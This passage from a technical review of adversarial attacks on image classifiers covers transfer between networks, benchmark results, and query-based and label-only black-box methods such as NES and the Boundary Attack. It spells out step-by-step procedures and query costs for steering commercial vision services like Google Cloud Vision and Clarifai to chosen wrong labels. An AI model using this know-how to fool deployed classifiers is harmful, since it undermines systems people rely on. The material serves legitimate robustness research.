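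The researchers next mapped how five networks labelled altered versions of a photograph of an anemone fish. They changed the image along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random one. On the resulting plane, each network labelled the image correctly only in a limited area around the original, and the boundaries of the five areas lay close together. An untargeted attacker only has to move the image out of this shared area. A change that takes it past VGG-16's boundary will often take it past the other networks' boundaries too, whichever wrong labels they then give it.

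A targeted attack must produce one chosen label, and most labels did not appear anywhere on the plane. VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 each gave only 9 or 10 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels across it, and ResNet-101 and GoogLeNet each gave 21. Farther from the photograph, the networks also assigned different labels to the same points. This helps explain why a single step rarely reaches a chosen label. It is weaker evidence about attacks with many steps, which can leave the plane, and it comes from only one photograph.

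A second plane, drawn through a targeted ensemble image, is more relevant to those attacks. All four networks in the ensemble gave the target label in regions that lined up well. ResNet-101, which was left out of the ensemble, gave it in a much smaller region with nearly the same centre. An image made on one network can easily land in a part of that network's target region that no other network shares. Optimising against four networks pushes the image toward the part where their target regions overlap, and a fifth network is more likely to give the target label there too.

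Small pockets of error cause a similar problem for untargeted attacks. VGG-16 had such a pocket inside the region where it otherwise recognised the anemone fish, but the other networks had none there. An attacker who stops at the surrogate's first mistake may therefore find an image that fools only the surrogate.

### Explanations of transferability

These measurements describe where transfer succeeds, but leave open why separately trained networks should have similar weaknesses. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) started from the gradients. If an attacker moves an image a short distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, the victim's loss rises by approximately

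ε · ‖∇v‖ · cos θ,

where ‖∇v‖ is the length of the victim's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. A victim is easier to attack if its loss reacts strongly to small changes and if its gradient points roughly the same way as the surrogate's. With the cosines that Liu and colleagues measured, a short step on a surrogate would do only 1% to 4% of the damage of an equally long step on the victim itself. This agrees with their finding that images with an RMSD below 2 seldom transferred.

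Demontis and colleagues also found that simpler, more strongly regularised models tend to make better surrogates. A complex model's loss can change irregularly, and an attack then follows irregularities that the victim model does not share. Their experiments covered digits, faces and Android malware, so it remains unclear how well the account fits large ImageNet networks. The formula also applies only to small perturbations, while the images that transferred on ImageNet had large ones.

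Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed transfer to the training data in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Photographs contain many patterns that help to predict the label, and some are so faint that a small change can reverse them. People ignore these "non-robust features", but a network trained only for accuracy uses them. Two networks trained on similar photographs will learn many of the same ones, so a change that adds the faint patterns of another class will mislead both.

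"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) tested whether adversarial alterations carry real information about the classes by altering training images so that a network assigned each one to another class, then relabelling the images with that class. The new labels looked wrong to a person, but a new network trained on these images classified ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs far better than chance, so the alterations must have carried such information. Architectures that learned more from the altered images were also easier to fool with adversarial images made for the original network.

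Shared features would also explain what Liu and colleagues called the "same mistake effect". When an untargeted image made on VGG-16 fooled two networks at once, the two gave the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases. Some wrong labels were common, and "jigsaw puzzle" alone made up 7% to 15% of the answers, depending on the network. But two networks choosing independently among their most common wrong labels would have agreed on only about 2% of images. Different networks' features evidently overlap enough to produce some of the same mistakes, but not enough for targeted images made on a single surrogate to reliably get the target label from other networks.

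The two explanations are compatible, because shared features would produce partly aligned gradients. Under the first, a failed transfer reflects the geometry of a particular pair of models, while under the second, it means the attack used features specific to the surrogate.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, compare failures to transfer to overfitting. A model trained on too few pictures learns their peculiarities and does badly on new ones. Similarly, an adversarial image optimised against a single surrogate model comes to depend on that model's peculiarities. Training on altered copies of the pictures helps prevent overfitting, so Guo and colleagues proposed attacking altered copies of the surrogate.

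Their theory places the surrogate and the victim in the same neighbourhood of possible models, but measures the distance between two models only by the difference in their average loss. Two classifiers with equal average losses are therefore at distance zero even if they make entirely different mistakes, so this definition gives no reason to expect neighbours to share adversarial examples. The overfitting comparison is still useful for designing attacks.

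### Overfitting in the 2026 benchmark

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows overfitting clearly because it runs more than a hundred attacks under common settings. It uses 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The surrogate is ResNet-50 unless an attack requires otherwise. The victims include three other convolutional networks, five defended systems, and four vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Untargeted attacks run for 10 steps and targeted attacks for 300.

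The table gives untargeted success rates for images made on ResNet-50. The last four attacks use momentum, and the last three also alter the image before each gradient calculation.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT, a transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| Momentum (MI-FGSM) | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
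| Resizing and padding (DIM) | 98.7% | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% |
| Learned transformations (L2T) | 99.5% | 95.1% | 90.7% | 63.2% |
| Transformations and noise (OPS) | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% |

I-FGSM beats FGSM on the surrogate, ResNet-50, but FGSM does better on every other network in the table. This confirms on modern networks what Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio noticed in 2016. I-FGSM's ten steps fit the change closely to ResNet-50, while FGSM's single step stays nearer to the directions that networks have in common. An attacker therefore learns little about transfer from success on the surrogate, where every attack except FGSM scores almost 100%.

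### Momentum, altered inputs and mixed features

Momentum keeps a running total of past gradients, so that the direction at one point counts for less:

gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + ∇ₓJ(xₖ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)‖₁,

xₖ₊₁ = Clip{ xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁) }.

The factor μ sets how quickly old gradients fade, and dividing by the ℓ₁ norm stops one large gradient from dominating the total. Suppose μ is 1 and a pixel's gradient has been positive for five steps, then turns negative for one step at a similar size. I-FGSM immediately starts decreasing the pixel's value, while the momentum version keeps increasing it. Momentum raised the success rate on VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9% without requiring more gradient computations.

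Input transformations make the image work under varied conditions. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives a general formula for attacks of this kind:

maximise E_T[ J(T(x + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here T is a random alteration of the image and E_T is the average over these alterations. DIM, one of the earliest examples, resizes the image at random and pads it back to a fixed size before computing each gradient. A perturbation that works only when it lines up exactly with the surrogate's filters loses its effect under resizing, so the attack favours perturbations that still work after resizing. Later methods shuffle and rotate blocks of the image, bend it slightly, or blend in a faint picture from another class. L2T searches for the best combination of alterations at each step.

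OPS, a method by Guo and colleagues, applies random noise as well as random transformations to the image. It computes the surrogate's gradient for each combination, averages the results and takes a momentum step. With T steps, N_p transformations and N_e noise patterns, this takes T · (N_p · N_e + 1) gradients. Ten steps with one of each take 20 gradients, and ten steps with thirty of each take 9,010. The extra gradients increase computing time but require no additional queries.

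Clean Feature Mixup (CFM), a targeted attack, applies a similar idea inside the network. It takes the intermediate values that the surrogate computes for the altered image and randomly blends them with those of unaltered images, so the change must still produce the target label when features of other objects are present. With images made on ResNet-50, CFM produced the chosen label in 54.2% of cases on VGG-16 and 21.6% on ViT, compared with 22.8% and 2.4% for a simpler method that only raises the target's logit.

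These remedies fit the overfitting account, but their success does not show which part of it is right. In *Transferability Bound Theory*, Fan, Li and colleagues describe a prevailing belief that adversarial examples transfer better when they are "flatter", meaning that the loss changes little around them. MEF, an attack designed to find flat regions, averaged 77.5%, the highest in the benchmark's group of gradient-based attacks, compared with 38.3% for momentum alone. But MEF also samples many points around the image, and other attacks that average gradients over nearby points improved too, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of flatness from the benefit of averaging.

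In the benchmark, several newer gradient-based attacks did worse than an older one, VMI-FGSM, which suggests that their inventors had compared them with weak alternatives. Wang and colleagues also warn that many studies test adversarial images with unrounded pixel values. They recommend saving the images as files before testing them, because an attacker who sends an image file has to round each value to one of 256 levels.

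### Ten years of progress on chosen labels

The targeted part of the benchmark includes several attacks designed for untargeted use, so readers can see how much less effective the same method is when it must produce a chosen label.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | VGG-16, any wrong label | VGG-16, chosen label | ViT, any wrong label | ViT, chosen label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elastic bending (DeCoWA) | 98.7% | 20.7% | 59.8% | 7.2% |
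| Shuffled, rotated blocks (BSR) | 96.8% | 27.2% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| Learned transformations (L2T) | 95.1% | 80.5% | 63.2% | 41.5% |

The targeted attacks ran for thirty times as many steps as the untargeted ones but succeeded less often in every case. The gap varies widely between methods, so a high untargeted success rate is a poor guide to an attack's targeted performance. On VGG-16, DeCoWA is slightly better than L2T at causing any wrong label, but L2T is nearly four times as successful at producing a chosen one.

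From Wang and colleagues' figures, L2T's average over the seven undefended networks other than the surrogate works out at 78%. They single out a different method, Everywhere Attack, as the best of its group, although its average is lower, at 54%. Everywhere Attack targets many small regions of the image together, so that the change can take effect wherever the victim model's attention falls. Wang and colleagues included L2T only for reference, and its inventors did not design it for targeted attacks.

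The original ensemble method of Liu and colleagues did badly on the newer networks. Its images fooled the four vision transformers in 32% to 68% of cases in the untargeted test, but produced the chosen label in less than 1% of cases in the targeted test. The success rates of 11% to 46% in 2016 had come from older convolutional networks and from changes about twice as large as the benchmark allows. A later ensemble attack, MBA, retrains the surrogate to obtain many plausible variants and attacks them together. It produced the chosen label on the same transformers in 15% to 69% of cases.

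Commercial services have also become easier to steer toward a chosen answer. *S4ST* (2024) mainly rescales the image during the attack and needs no extra training data. It averaged 69.6% targeted success against three commercial image-recognition services, compared with the 18% that Liu and colleagues achieved on Clarifai. The services and scoring differ, so the two numbers do not measure the rate of progress precisely. On a standard set of ImageNet-style photographs, *S4ST* averaged 77.7% in a test with ten target labels.

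### Victims with adversarial training

One of the benchmark's defended models was trained on adversarial examples. Untargeted attacks still appear to fool it 40.0% of the time with FGSM, 39.7% with I-FGSM and 40.6% with momentum. Taken at face value, these rates would make I-FGSM about five times as successful against this model as against an undefended ViT, where it scored 7.5%.

The explanation is almost certainly the network's ordinary errors. Wang and colleagues define success as

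ASR = share of altered images for which f(x′) ≠ y,

which includes every image that the victim would have misclassified without an attack. Their photographs are probably the development set from a 2017 contest, which also had 1,000 images. As Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, explain, the organisers labelled new photographs with an ordinary ImageNet classifier and then checked the labels by hand. An ordinary network will therefore get most of them right to begin with. The procedure gives no such assurance for an adversarially trained network, since adversarial training usually costs accuracy on normal images.

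The benchmark's tables don't include this network's error rate on unaltered images, but it can be estimated from the weakest attacks. The lowest untargeted score against the network is 38.4%, and many weak attacks score between 39% and 41%. If 38.4% is the ordinary error rate, then I-FGSM caused errors on only about 2% of the images the network would otherwise have classified correctly. The figure is about 17% for L2T, which scored 48.6%, and about 37% for OPS, which scored 60.9%. It is about 53% for DRA, which retrains the surrogate before the attack and has the highest score in the benchmark, 70.8%. If the ordinary error rate is lower than 38.4%, all these estimates rise.

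The targeted results do not have this problem, because an ordinary error seldom matches the label the attacker chose. Every targeted attack except OPS succeeded on 0% to 0.3% of images against the adversarially trained network. L2T succeeded on 0.2%, compared with 80.5% on VGG-16. Both explanations of transferability predict a large drop, because adversarial training makes a network rely less on the faint features that ordinary networks share and makes the loss less sensitive to small changes.

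This is strong evidence that a chosen label seldom carries over from an ordinary surrogate to an adversarially trained victim at this budget. It is weaker evidence about an attacker who knows of the defence and prepares a matching surrogate. DRA's untargeted score suggests that the choice of surrogate matters here too. Some defences also help less than others. HGD, one of the five, uses a trained filter to remove adversarial noise before classification, but L2T still produced the chosen label against it in 86.8% of cases.

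OPS is the exception, with a reported targeted success rate of 45.2% against the adversarially trained network. Its rate is 36% to 70% against the other four defences, but only 13% to 34% against the undefended networks other than the surrogate. This would mean that the defences make networks easier to steer toward a chosen label, which would be very strange.

Wang and colleagues give only one success formula, which counts any wrong label. They cannot have used it for the other targeted attacks, because ordinary errors alone would have raised those scores on the adversarially trained network far above zero. Most likely, the OPS figures for defended models count any wrong label, while the other targeted results count only the chosen label. If so, the 45.2% would be mostly ordinary errors. Guo and colleagues also wrote the OPS objective for untargeted attacks, so someone had to adapt both the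 attack and its scoring for this test.

The OPS figures for undefended victim models appear to really be targeted success rates. They average 24%, less than a third of L2T's 78%, even though OPS is the strongest untargeted attack in the benchmark.

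## The 2018 attack on Google Cloud Vision by estimating gradients from queries

An attacker who can query the victim model and see its scores can estimate its gradient from them, and so does not need a surrogate. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues used this method to make Inception v3 output labels they had chosen. They also made Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service, label a photograph of skiers as a dog. The main difficulty was the number of queries, because the obvious way to measure a gradient takes more than half a million of them for a single step.

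### One pixel value at a time

Let F(x) be a number that the attacker computes from the victim's scores, such as the logarithm of the target label's probability. To find how F responds to pixel value i, the attacker raises that value slightly, lowers it slightly, and compares the results:

ĝᵢ = ( F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h.

Here eᵢ is a change to value i alone, and h is a small step. This finite difference takes two queries per value, so estimating one full gradient for Inception's 268,203 input values takes 536,406 queries.

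*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) avoids computing the full gradient. It picks 128 values at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries, updates only those values and then picks another 128. It minimises the Carlini-Wagner objective, but replaces the logits, which a black-box attacker cannot see, with log probabilities. The logarithm matters because a confident network gives most labels probabilities near zero, where even a tenfold rise is a tiny change in absolute terms. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) found that their own attack needed an average of 107 queries with the logarithm and 579 without it.

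On small images, ZOO was far more reliable than a substitute model at making the classifier output a chosen label. It succeeded in 98.9% of targeted attempts on MNIST and 96.8% on CIFAR-10, while attacks through a substitute reached at most 26.7% and 11.5%. But ZOO could use 256,000 queries on one CIFAR-10 image for each value of c it tried, while training the substitute took about 4,800 in total, by the doubling rule.

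For Inception v3, Chen and colleagues searched for a perturbation of only 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it to the size of the photograph, so they had only 3,072 values to find. Their untargeted attack succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images, with at most 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries, per image. The average ℓ₂ change was about three times that of the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack.

For their one targeted attack on this network, the researchers chose a hard case. They used an image of a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed, and the target was "grand piano", to which the network gave a probability of 0.0006%. They enlarged the perturbation to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128 pixels as the search went on, and sampled more often from the regions that had changed most. The attack first succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries. "Grand piano" was then the top label, but its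 probability was just over 0.6%, and every other label's was lower still.

### Random directions

Ilyas and colleagues changed all the pixel values at once, in random directions. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), starts by replacing F(x) with its average over slightly noisy copies of the image:

F_σ(x) = E[ F(x + σδ) ],

where each entry of δ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the size of the noise. A noisy copy θ = x + σδ has a probability density proportional to exp(−‖θ − x‖² / 2σ²). When the average is written as an integral over θ, only this density depends on x. Differentiating it brings down a factor of (θ − x)/σ², which equals δ/σ, so

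∇F_σ(x) = (1/σ) · E[ F(x + σδ) · δ ].

The right-hand side contains nothing but scores and random numbers that the attacker drew. In practice, the attacker estimates it from n directions, querying each one forwards and backwards:

ĝ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ ( F(x + σδᵢ) − F(x − σδᵢ) ) / 2σ ] · δᵢ.

The part in square brackets is again a finite difference, this time along δᵢ. Each direction gets a positive weight if it raises the score and a negative weight if it lowers it. Subtracting the backward query also cancels F(x), which would otherwise multiply every random direction and obscure the small differences in score between them.

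The attacker then takes an ordinary PGD step with ĝ in place of the gradient. The step adds α · sign(ĝ) to the image to increase F, the log probability of the wanted label. Ilyas and colleagues used α = 0.01 and a budget of 0.05, so five steps in the same direction move a pixel value to the edge of the budget.

### Why poor estimates are enough

The estimate is very inaccurate. Suppose the true gradient g has length 1 and the image has d values. For small σ, the estimate is the average of n vectors of the form (g·δᵢ)δᵢ. Its dot product with g is about 1 on average. Each vector has a typical length of √d, and because random directions in so many dimensions are almost at right angles, the average of n vectors has a length of about √(d/n). The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore about

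1 / √(d/n) = √(n/d).

With 50 directions on an Inception-sized image, that is √(50/268,203), or 0.014. *QEBA* (2020) proves a similar result for attackers who see only labels, with an extra factor between 2/π and 1.

The paper gives a sample size of 50, but its formula and pseudocode define sample size differently. In the formula, the 50 samples include both members of each pair, so there are 25 directions and the cosine is about 0.010. The median attack took 11,550 queries, which is exactly 231 times 50 and so is consistent with the formula's definition.

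These cosines are no better than the 0.01 to 0.04 that Liu and colleagues measured between different networks, yet targeted images made on a single surrogate almost never transferred to another network. The difference is that a surrogate's error persists from step to step, whereas the NES error is random and new each time, so it partly cancels while the small correct part accumulates. If the gradient never changed, 231 estimates from 25 directions each would together be as good as one estimate from 5,775 directions, with a cosine of about 0.15.

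The gradient changes slowly as the attack alters the image. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, found a typical cosine of about 0.9 between the true gradients at successive steps of an NES attack. To test how accurate a single step has to be, they copied a random 20% of the gradient's signs and chose the rest by coin toss, so about 60% of the signs were correct. One step with ε = 0.05 then caused a wrong answer on more than 60% of ImageNet photographs.

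A single NES estimate is far less accurate than that. If every pixel value mattered equally, an estimate from 50 directions would get the gradient's sign right for about 50.5% of them. Getting 60% right would take about 17,000 directions, or 34,000 queries, for a single step. That is roughly three times the median for an entire targeted attack made up of many less accurate steps.

The linear cat-and-dog classifier shows why random directions also work better than single pixels here. With 100 queries, an attacker can measure either 50 pixels or 50 random directions. Measuring 50 pixels gives their signs with certainty, and changing those pixels by the full 0.02 lowers the score by 0.01. Measuring 50 random directions gives the right sign for about 52.8% of all 10,000 pixels, and changing every pixel by 0.02 according to these signs lowers the score by about 0.11. Both estimates have the same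 cosine with the gradient, 0.07, but the ℓ∞ budget limits how far any one pixel can move, so the attacker gains more from weak information about every pixel than from certain information about a few.

### Full scores, one score, or only a label

Commercial services often return less than a full list of probabilities, so Ilyas and colleagues tested three levels of access. They attacked their own copy of Inception v3 with ε = 0.05 and a random target label for each image. They used 1,000 images for the first two levels and 100 for the third. The last column is based on the price they quote for a Clarifai service in 2018, $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500.

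| What the attacker sees | Chosen label reached | Median queries | Cost at the 2018 price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilities of all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 | about $22 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | about $113 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | about $6,470 |

When the attacker can see full scores, some images need far more queries than the median. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the study, reports the same success rate with a mean of 24,780 queries, more than twice the median. It also reports a mean of 4,910 on CIFAR-10, whose images have 87 times fewer values. The number of queries therefore grew much more slowly than the size of the image, although the CIFAR-10 network also had only ten labels. A larger image makes it harder to find the right direction for the perturbation,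 but it also gives the attacker more pixels to change.

The second setting needs a different starting point. If the victim reports only its top label, a photograph of skiers returns no score for "dog", and the attacker has nothing to increase. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started from a photograph of the target class and moved it toward the original:

1. Take a photograph that the victim labels "dog" and move each pixel value to within 0.5 of the skiers photograph.
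2. Estimate the gradient of the "dog" score with NES and take a step that raises it.
3. Tighten the limit from 0.5 to 0.499 and move the pixel values inside it.
4. If "dog" is no longer among the reported labels, try a smaller step. If that fails too, loosen the limit again and tighten it more gradually.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the image is within 0.05 of the skiers.

The image keeps the target label throughout while the attack reduces its distance from the original. Going from 0.5 to 0.05 takes at least 450 reductions, and at 50 queries per estimate, these alone require at least 22,500 queries, nearly half the median. The Boundary Attack, developed at the same time, also starts from an image of the target class.

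In the third setting there is no score at all, so the attacker has to construct one. Ilyas and colleagues added small random noise to the current image 50 times and counted how often the target label survived. An image well inside the "dog" region keeps its label under noise, while one near the edge often loses it. For a victim that returns its k best labels in order, the proxy score is

S(x) = average over the noisy copies of ( k − rank of the target label ),

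which for k = 1 amounts, up to a constant, to the share of copies labelled "dog". The attacker then uses S in place of the missing probability and proceeds as in the second setting.

The noisy copies account for almost all the extra queries. Each evaluation of S takes 50 queries, so a gradient estimate that took 50 queries when one score was still visible takes 2,500 once that score is hidden. At the median, both attacks used roughly 1,000 gradient estimates per image.

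The dollar figures are only illustrative, because the quoted price was for a Clarifai detector of unsuitable images, which has two classes, while the query counts come from Inception v3, which has 1,000. At the same price, ZOO's 3.9 million queries for the bagel would have cost about $9,350. An attacker would have to pay these costs again for every new image, whereas the substitutes that Papernot and colleagues trained could be reused. Someone with thousands of images to alter might therefore still prefer a substitute.

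An attack takes even more queries if the image must keep the chosen label when rotated. In the 2017 version, the researchers designed ten images to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction by maximising the target label's average log probability over random rotations, with a perturbation budget of 0.1. The images kept the label in 95.7% of random rotations, but each took 3.78 million queries on average.

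### The skiers labelled as a dog

Google Cloud Vision was harder to attack than Inception v3. It had several thousand possible labels, and Google did not publish the list. It returned at most ten labels per image, and the number varied. The scores beside them seemed to be neither probabilities nor logits. Google had also trained the model on its own data, unlike the classifier in the 2016 substitute attack.

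The researchers used the method for partial scores on a photograph of skiers, which had received labels including "skiing" and "ski" but not "dog". Starting from a photograph of a dog, they produced an image that looked like the skiers but had "dog" as its top label, with a score of 91%. The next labels were "dog like mammal" at 87% and "snow" at 84%, so the service evidently still detected the winter scene even though the attack had replaced the main subject in the labels.

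The 2017 version also describes an untargeted attack on a photograph of a rifle. The researchers lowered the highest score among all gun-related labels instead of raising the score of one label. This way, replacing "rifle" with "firearm" would not count as a success.

Both demonstrations used single photographs, so they do not give a success rate for the service. The perturbation budget was 0.1, twice that of the Inception tests and about 1.6 times the 16/255 now common. Ilyas and colleagues compare their 94% and 99% success rates with the 18% that Liu and colleagues achieved on Clarifai, but the higher rates come from attacks on a network on the researchers' own machine.

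The slope is harder to estimate when a service accepts ordinary image files. In the Inception tests, the noise scale σ was 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit file. Rounding to whole levels would erase nearly all of that noise from an unaltered photograph, so the attacker needs larger test changes, which make the estimate less accurate.

### Query counts since 2018

*Prior Convictions* showed that NES is close to the best possible estimator for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Reducing the number of queries therefore requires some prior knowledge of gradients. The gradient changes little from one step to the next, so the attack by Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry carries its estimate over between steps. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so the attack also uses one value for each small tile of the image. In untargeted ℓ∞ attacks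 on Inception v3 with a limit of 10,000 queries, NES failed on 22.2% of images and needed 1,735 queries on average when it succeeded. The new attack failed on 4.6% and needed 1,117.

By 2026, untargeted attacks needed far fewer queries. Krone and colleagues tested Inception v3 with the same query limit and ε = 0.05. Square Attack, a 2020 method based on random search, succeeded on 99.6% of images with an average of 221 queries and a median of 31. Their own attack, RIBA, which learns from past queries which perturbations are likely to work, succeeded on 99.2% with an average of 239 and a median of 66. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) says that strong score-based attacks need only dozens of queries. That is true of the typical image, but on the hardest 5% of images for each attack, Square Attack needed an average of 2,779 queries and RIBA 2,069.

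With 10,000 queries, RIBA also fooled an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model on 18% of 100 images. PGD with full access to the gradients fooled the model at the same rate, so hiding the gradients gave no measurable protection against this attack.

Counts from different papers are harder to compare. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) surveyed 20 black-box attacks in *Back in Black* and warned that results are comparable only when the attackers work under the same constraints. Yet a table in *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025) lists NES, with an ℓ∞ budget, beside attacks with ℓ₂ budgets. Budget size also matters. Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025) note in *GSBA^K* that even Square Attack has low success rates when the allowed change is small.

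Later attacks have overtaken NES, but *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) still describes NES's random-direction gradient estimator as widely used.

Combining queries with surrogate models has produced the largest reductions in the queries needed to reach a chosen label. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query-based attacks and found that the best score-based ones, both targeted and untargeted, used surrogates to guide the search. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) takes this approach furthest. The attacker uses the victim's scores only to set the weights of up to 20 public models, so the search covers at most 20 numbers instead of hundreds of thousands. It reached the chosen label in over 90% of cases with an average of three queries per image. This result depends on having public models that resemble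 the victim, which NES does not require.

Label-only attacks also take fewer queries than they used to, though they still take more than any other kind. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) puts the usual number for a targeted attack at 10,000 to 50,000, compared with 2.7 million in 2018. When the researchers started one label-only attack from a perturbation made on a public surrogate model, the average fell from 10,522 queries to 2,350, and half the images took no more than 12.

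## The Boundary Attack, which uses only the final label

The label-only NES attack needed a median of 2.7 million queries per targeted image because it had to turn labels into scores. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses the labels directly. It starts from an input that already has a label the attacker wants, even if it looks nothing like the original, and moves it toward the original while keeping that label. Most earlier attacks started from the original and moved away from it. The attacker needs no surrogate model, training data or scores.

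### One round of the attack

Let x be the original image, x̃ the current one and D the ℓ₂ distance between them. Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a random direction, scale it to length δ · D and add it to x̃. Then pull the result back onto the sphere of radius D around x, so that the image has changed but is no closer to the original.
2. Query the victim. If the wanted label is gone, discard the change and start a new round from x̃.
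3. Otherwise, move the image straight toward x by a small fraction η of the distance.
4. Query again. Keep the new image if it still has the wanted label, and go back to x̃ if not.

The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. Over a short enough distance, the decision boundary is nearly flat, so about half of all sideways moves from a point on it stay on the wanted side. If far fewer than half do, the sideways step size δ is too large for the local curvature, and the attack reduces it. If about half or more do, the attack increases δ. It also reduces the inward step size η when inward steps fail too often and increases it when they succeed too often. The search ends when η has shrunk almost to zero.

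An image with only two pixel values would be a point on a plane. Put the original, a cat, at (0, 0), ignore the limits on pixel values, and suppose the victim answers "dog" wherever the first coordinate is at least 3. The nearest "dog" is then (3, 0), at a distance of 3. The attack starts at (3, 4), at a distance of 5, with δ = 0.2 and η = 0.1. A plane offers only two sideways directions:

| Move | New point | Distance from the cat | Label | Outcome |
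| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sideways, down and to the right | (3.73, 3.33) | 5 | dog | try the inward step |
| Then inward by 10% | (3.35, 3.00) | 4.5 | dog | keep |
| Sideways, up and to the left | (2.16, 4.51) | 5 | cat | discard |

An inward step of 30% would have ended at (2.61, 2.33), on the cat's side, and the attack would have had to reduce η. Over many rounds, the point moves down toward (3, 0). The circle of radius 3 touches the boundary only there, so every further sideways move lands on the cat's side, and the steps shrink until the search stops.

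In two dimensions, half of all sideways moves go the right way. A photograph has far more dimensions, so a random move is almost at right angles to the most useful direction, and each accepted move makes very little progress.

### The starting image sets the goal

For an untargeted attack, Brendel and colleagues started from random pixel values and accepted any label except the correct one. For a targeted attack, they started from an image that the victim already assigned to the target class and kept that label throughout. The rest of the algorithm stays the same, whereas a gradient attack needs a new loss when the goal changes.

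In one example, the attack started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved toward a photograph of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, a person would have seen only the cat, but the network still labeled the image "dalmatian".

### Precision and its price

The researchers compared the attack with three white-box methods on 250 ImageNet photographs. They scored each attack by the median squared ℓ₂ distance divided by the number of pixel values. The table gives the scores for untargeted attacks in units of 10⁻⁷, and lower is better.

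| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Boundary Attack | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| DeepFool | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |

The table shows that an attacker who sees only labels can eventually find changes about as small as those found with full access to the model. It does not show that labels are more useful than gradients. FGSM takes a single step and is not designed for small ℓ₂ changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack ran with its default settings, which evidently left room for improvement, since DeepFool found smaller changes on all three networks.

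The Boundary Attack needed an average of 1.2 million queries per image, over 20 images, to reach this precision on ResNet-50. DeepFool needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradients, and the Carlini-Wagner attack needed 16,000 predictions and 16,000 gradients. At the Clarifai price that Ilyas and colleagues quoted, 1.2 million queries would have cost about $2,900.

Few attackers would need such precision. A score of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ means a typical change of about a seventh of one brightness level. Saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase most of that change. Brendel and colleagues point out that the change becomes hard to see long before the attack converges.

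Forcing a chosen label again required a larger change to the image. With random target classes on VGG-19, the score rose to 99 for the Boundary Attack and 57 for Carlini-Wagner. In terms of distance, which is the square root of the score, a targeted image was about 5.8 times as far from the original as an untargeted one for the Boundary Attack, and 3.2 times for Carlini-Wagner. The gap between the attacks was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the Boundary Attack scored 330 and Carlini-Wagner scored 300.

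The attack also worked on networks with defensive distillation, because it never uses the gradients that distillation hides.

Brendel and colleagues then attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognises more than 500 brands and one that recognises more than 10,000 celebrities. They cropped pictures to 100 by 100 pixels and ignored the confidence scores that Clarifai returned. An attack succeeded if the model returned a different name or no name. For a few pictures, including the Shell and SAP logos, the perturbation score was around 10⁻⁷, as on the ImageNet networks. Most pictures needed 10⁻³ to 10⁻², a typical change of 8 to 25 brightness levels, which left slightly visible noise in some. The researchers made no targeted attacks in this test. Because they chose the pictures themselves, the test shows that the method can work on a commercial service, but not how often it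 does.

### Learning from the rejected moves

The Boundary Attack learns nothing from a sideways move that loses the label, except that it should try another. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, made use of these failures. If a small move loses the label, the opposite move probably leads deeper into the wanted region. Their attack tries B small random moves u₁ to u_B from a point on the boundary and averages them:

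v = (1/B) Σ φ(x̃ + δu_b) · u_b,

where φ is +1 if the image still has the wanted label and −1 if not, and δ is now simply the length of a test move. Successful moves count as they are, failed ones count in reverse, and v points roughly at right angles to the boundary. The attack takes a long step along v, halving it if the label is lost, and then uses binary search to find the boundary again on the line back to the original.

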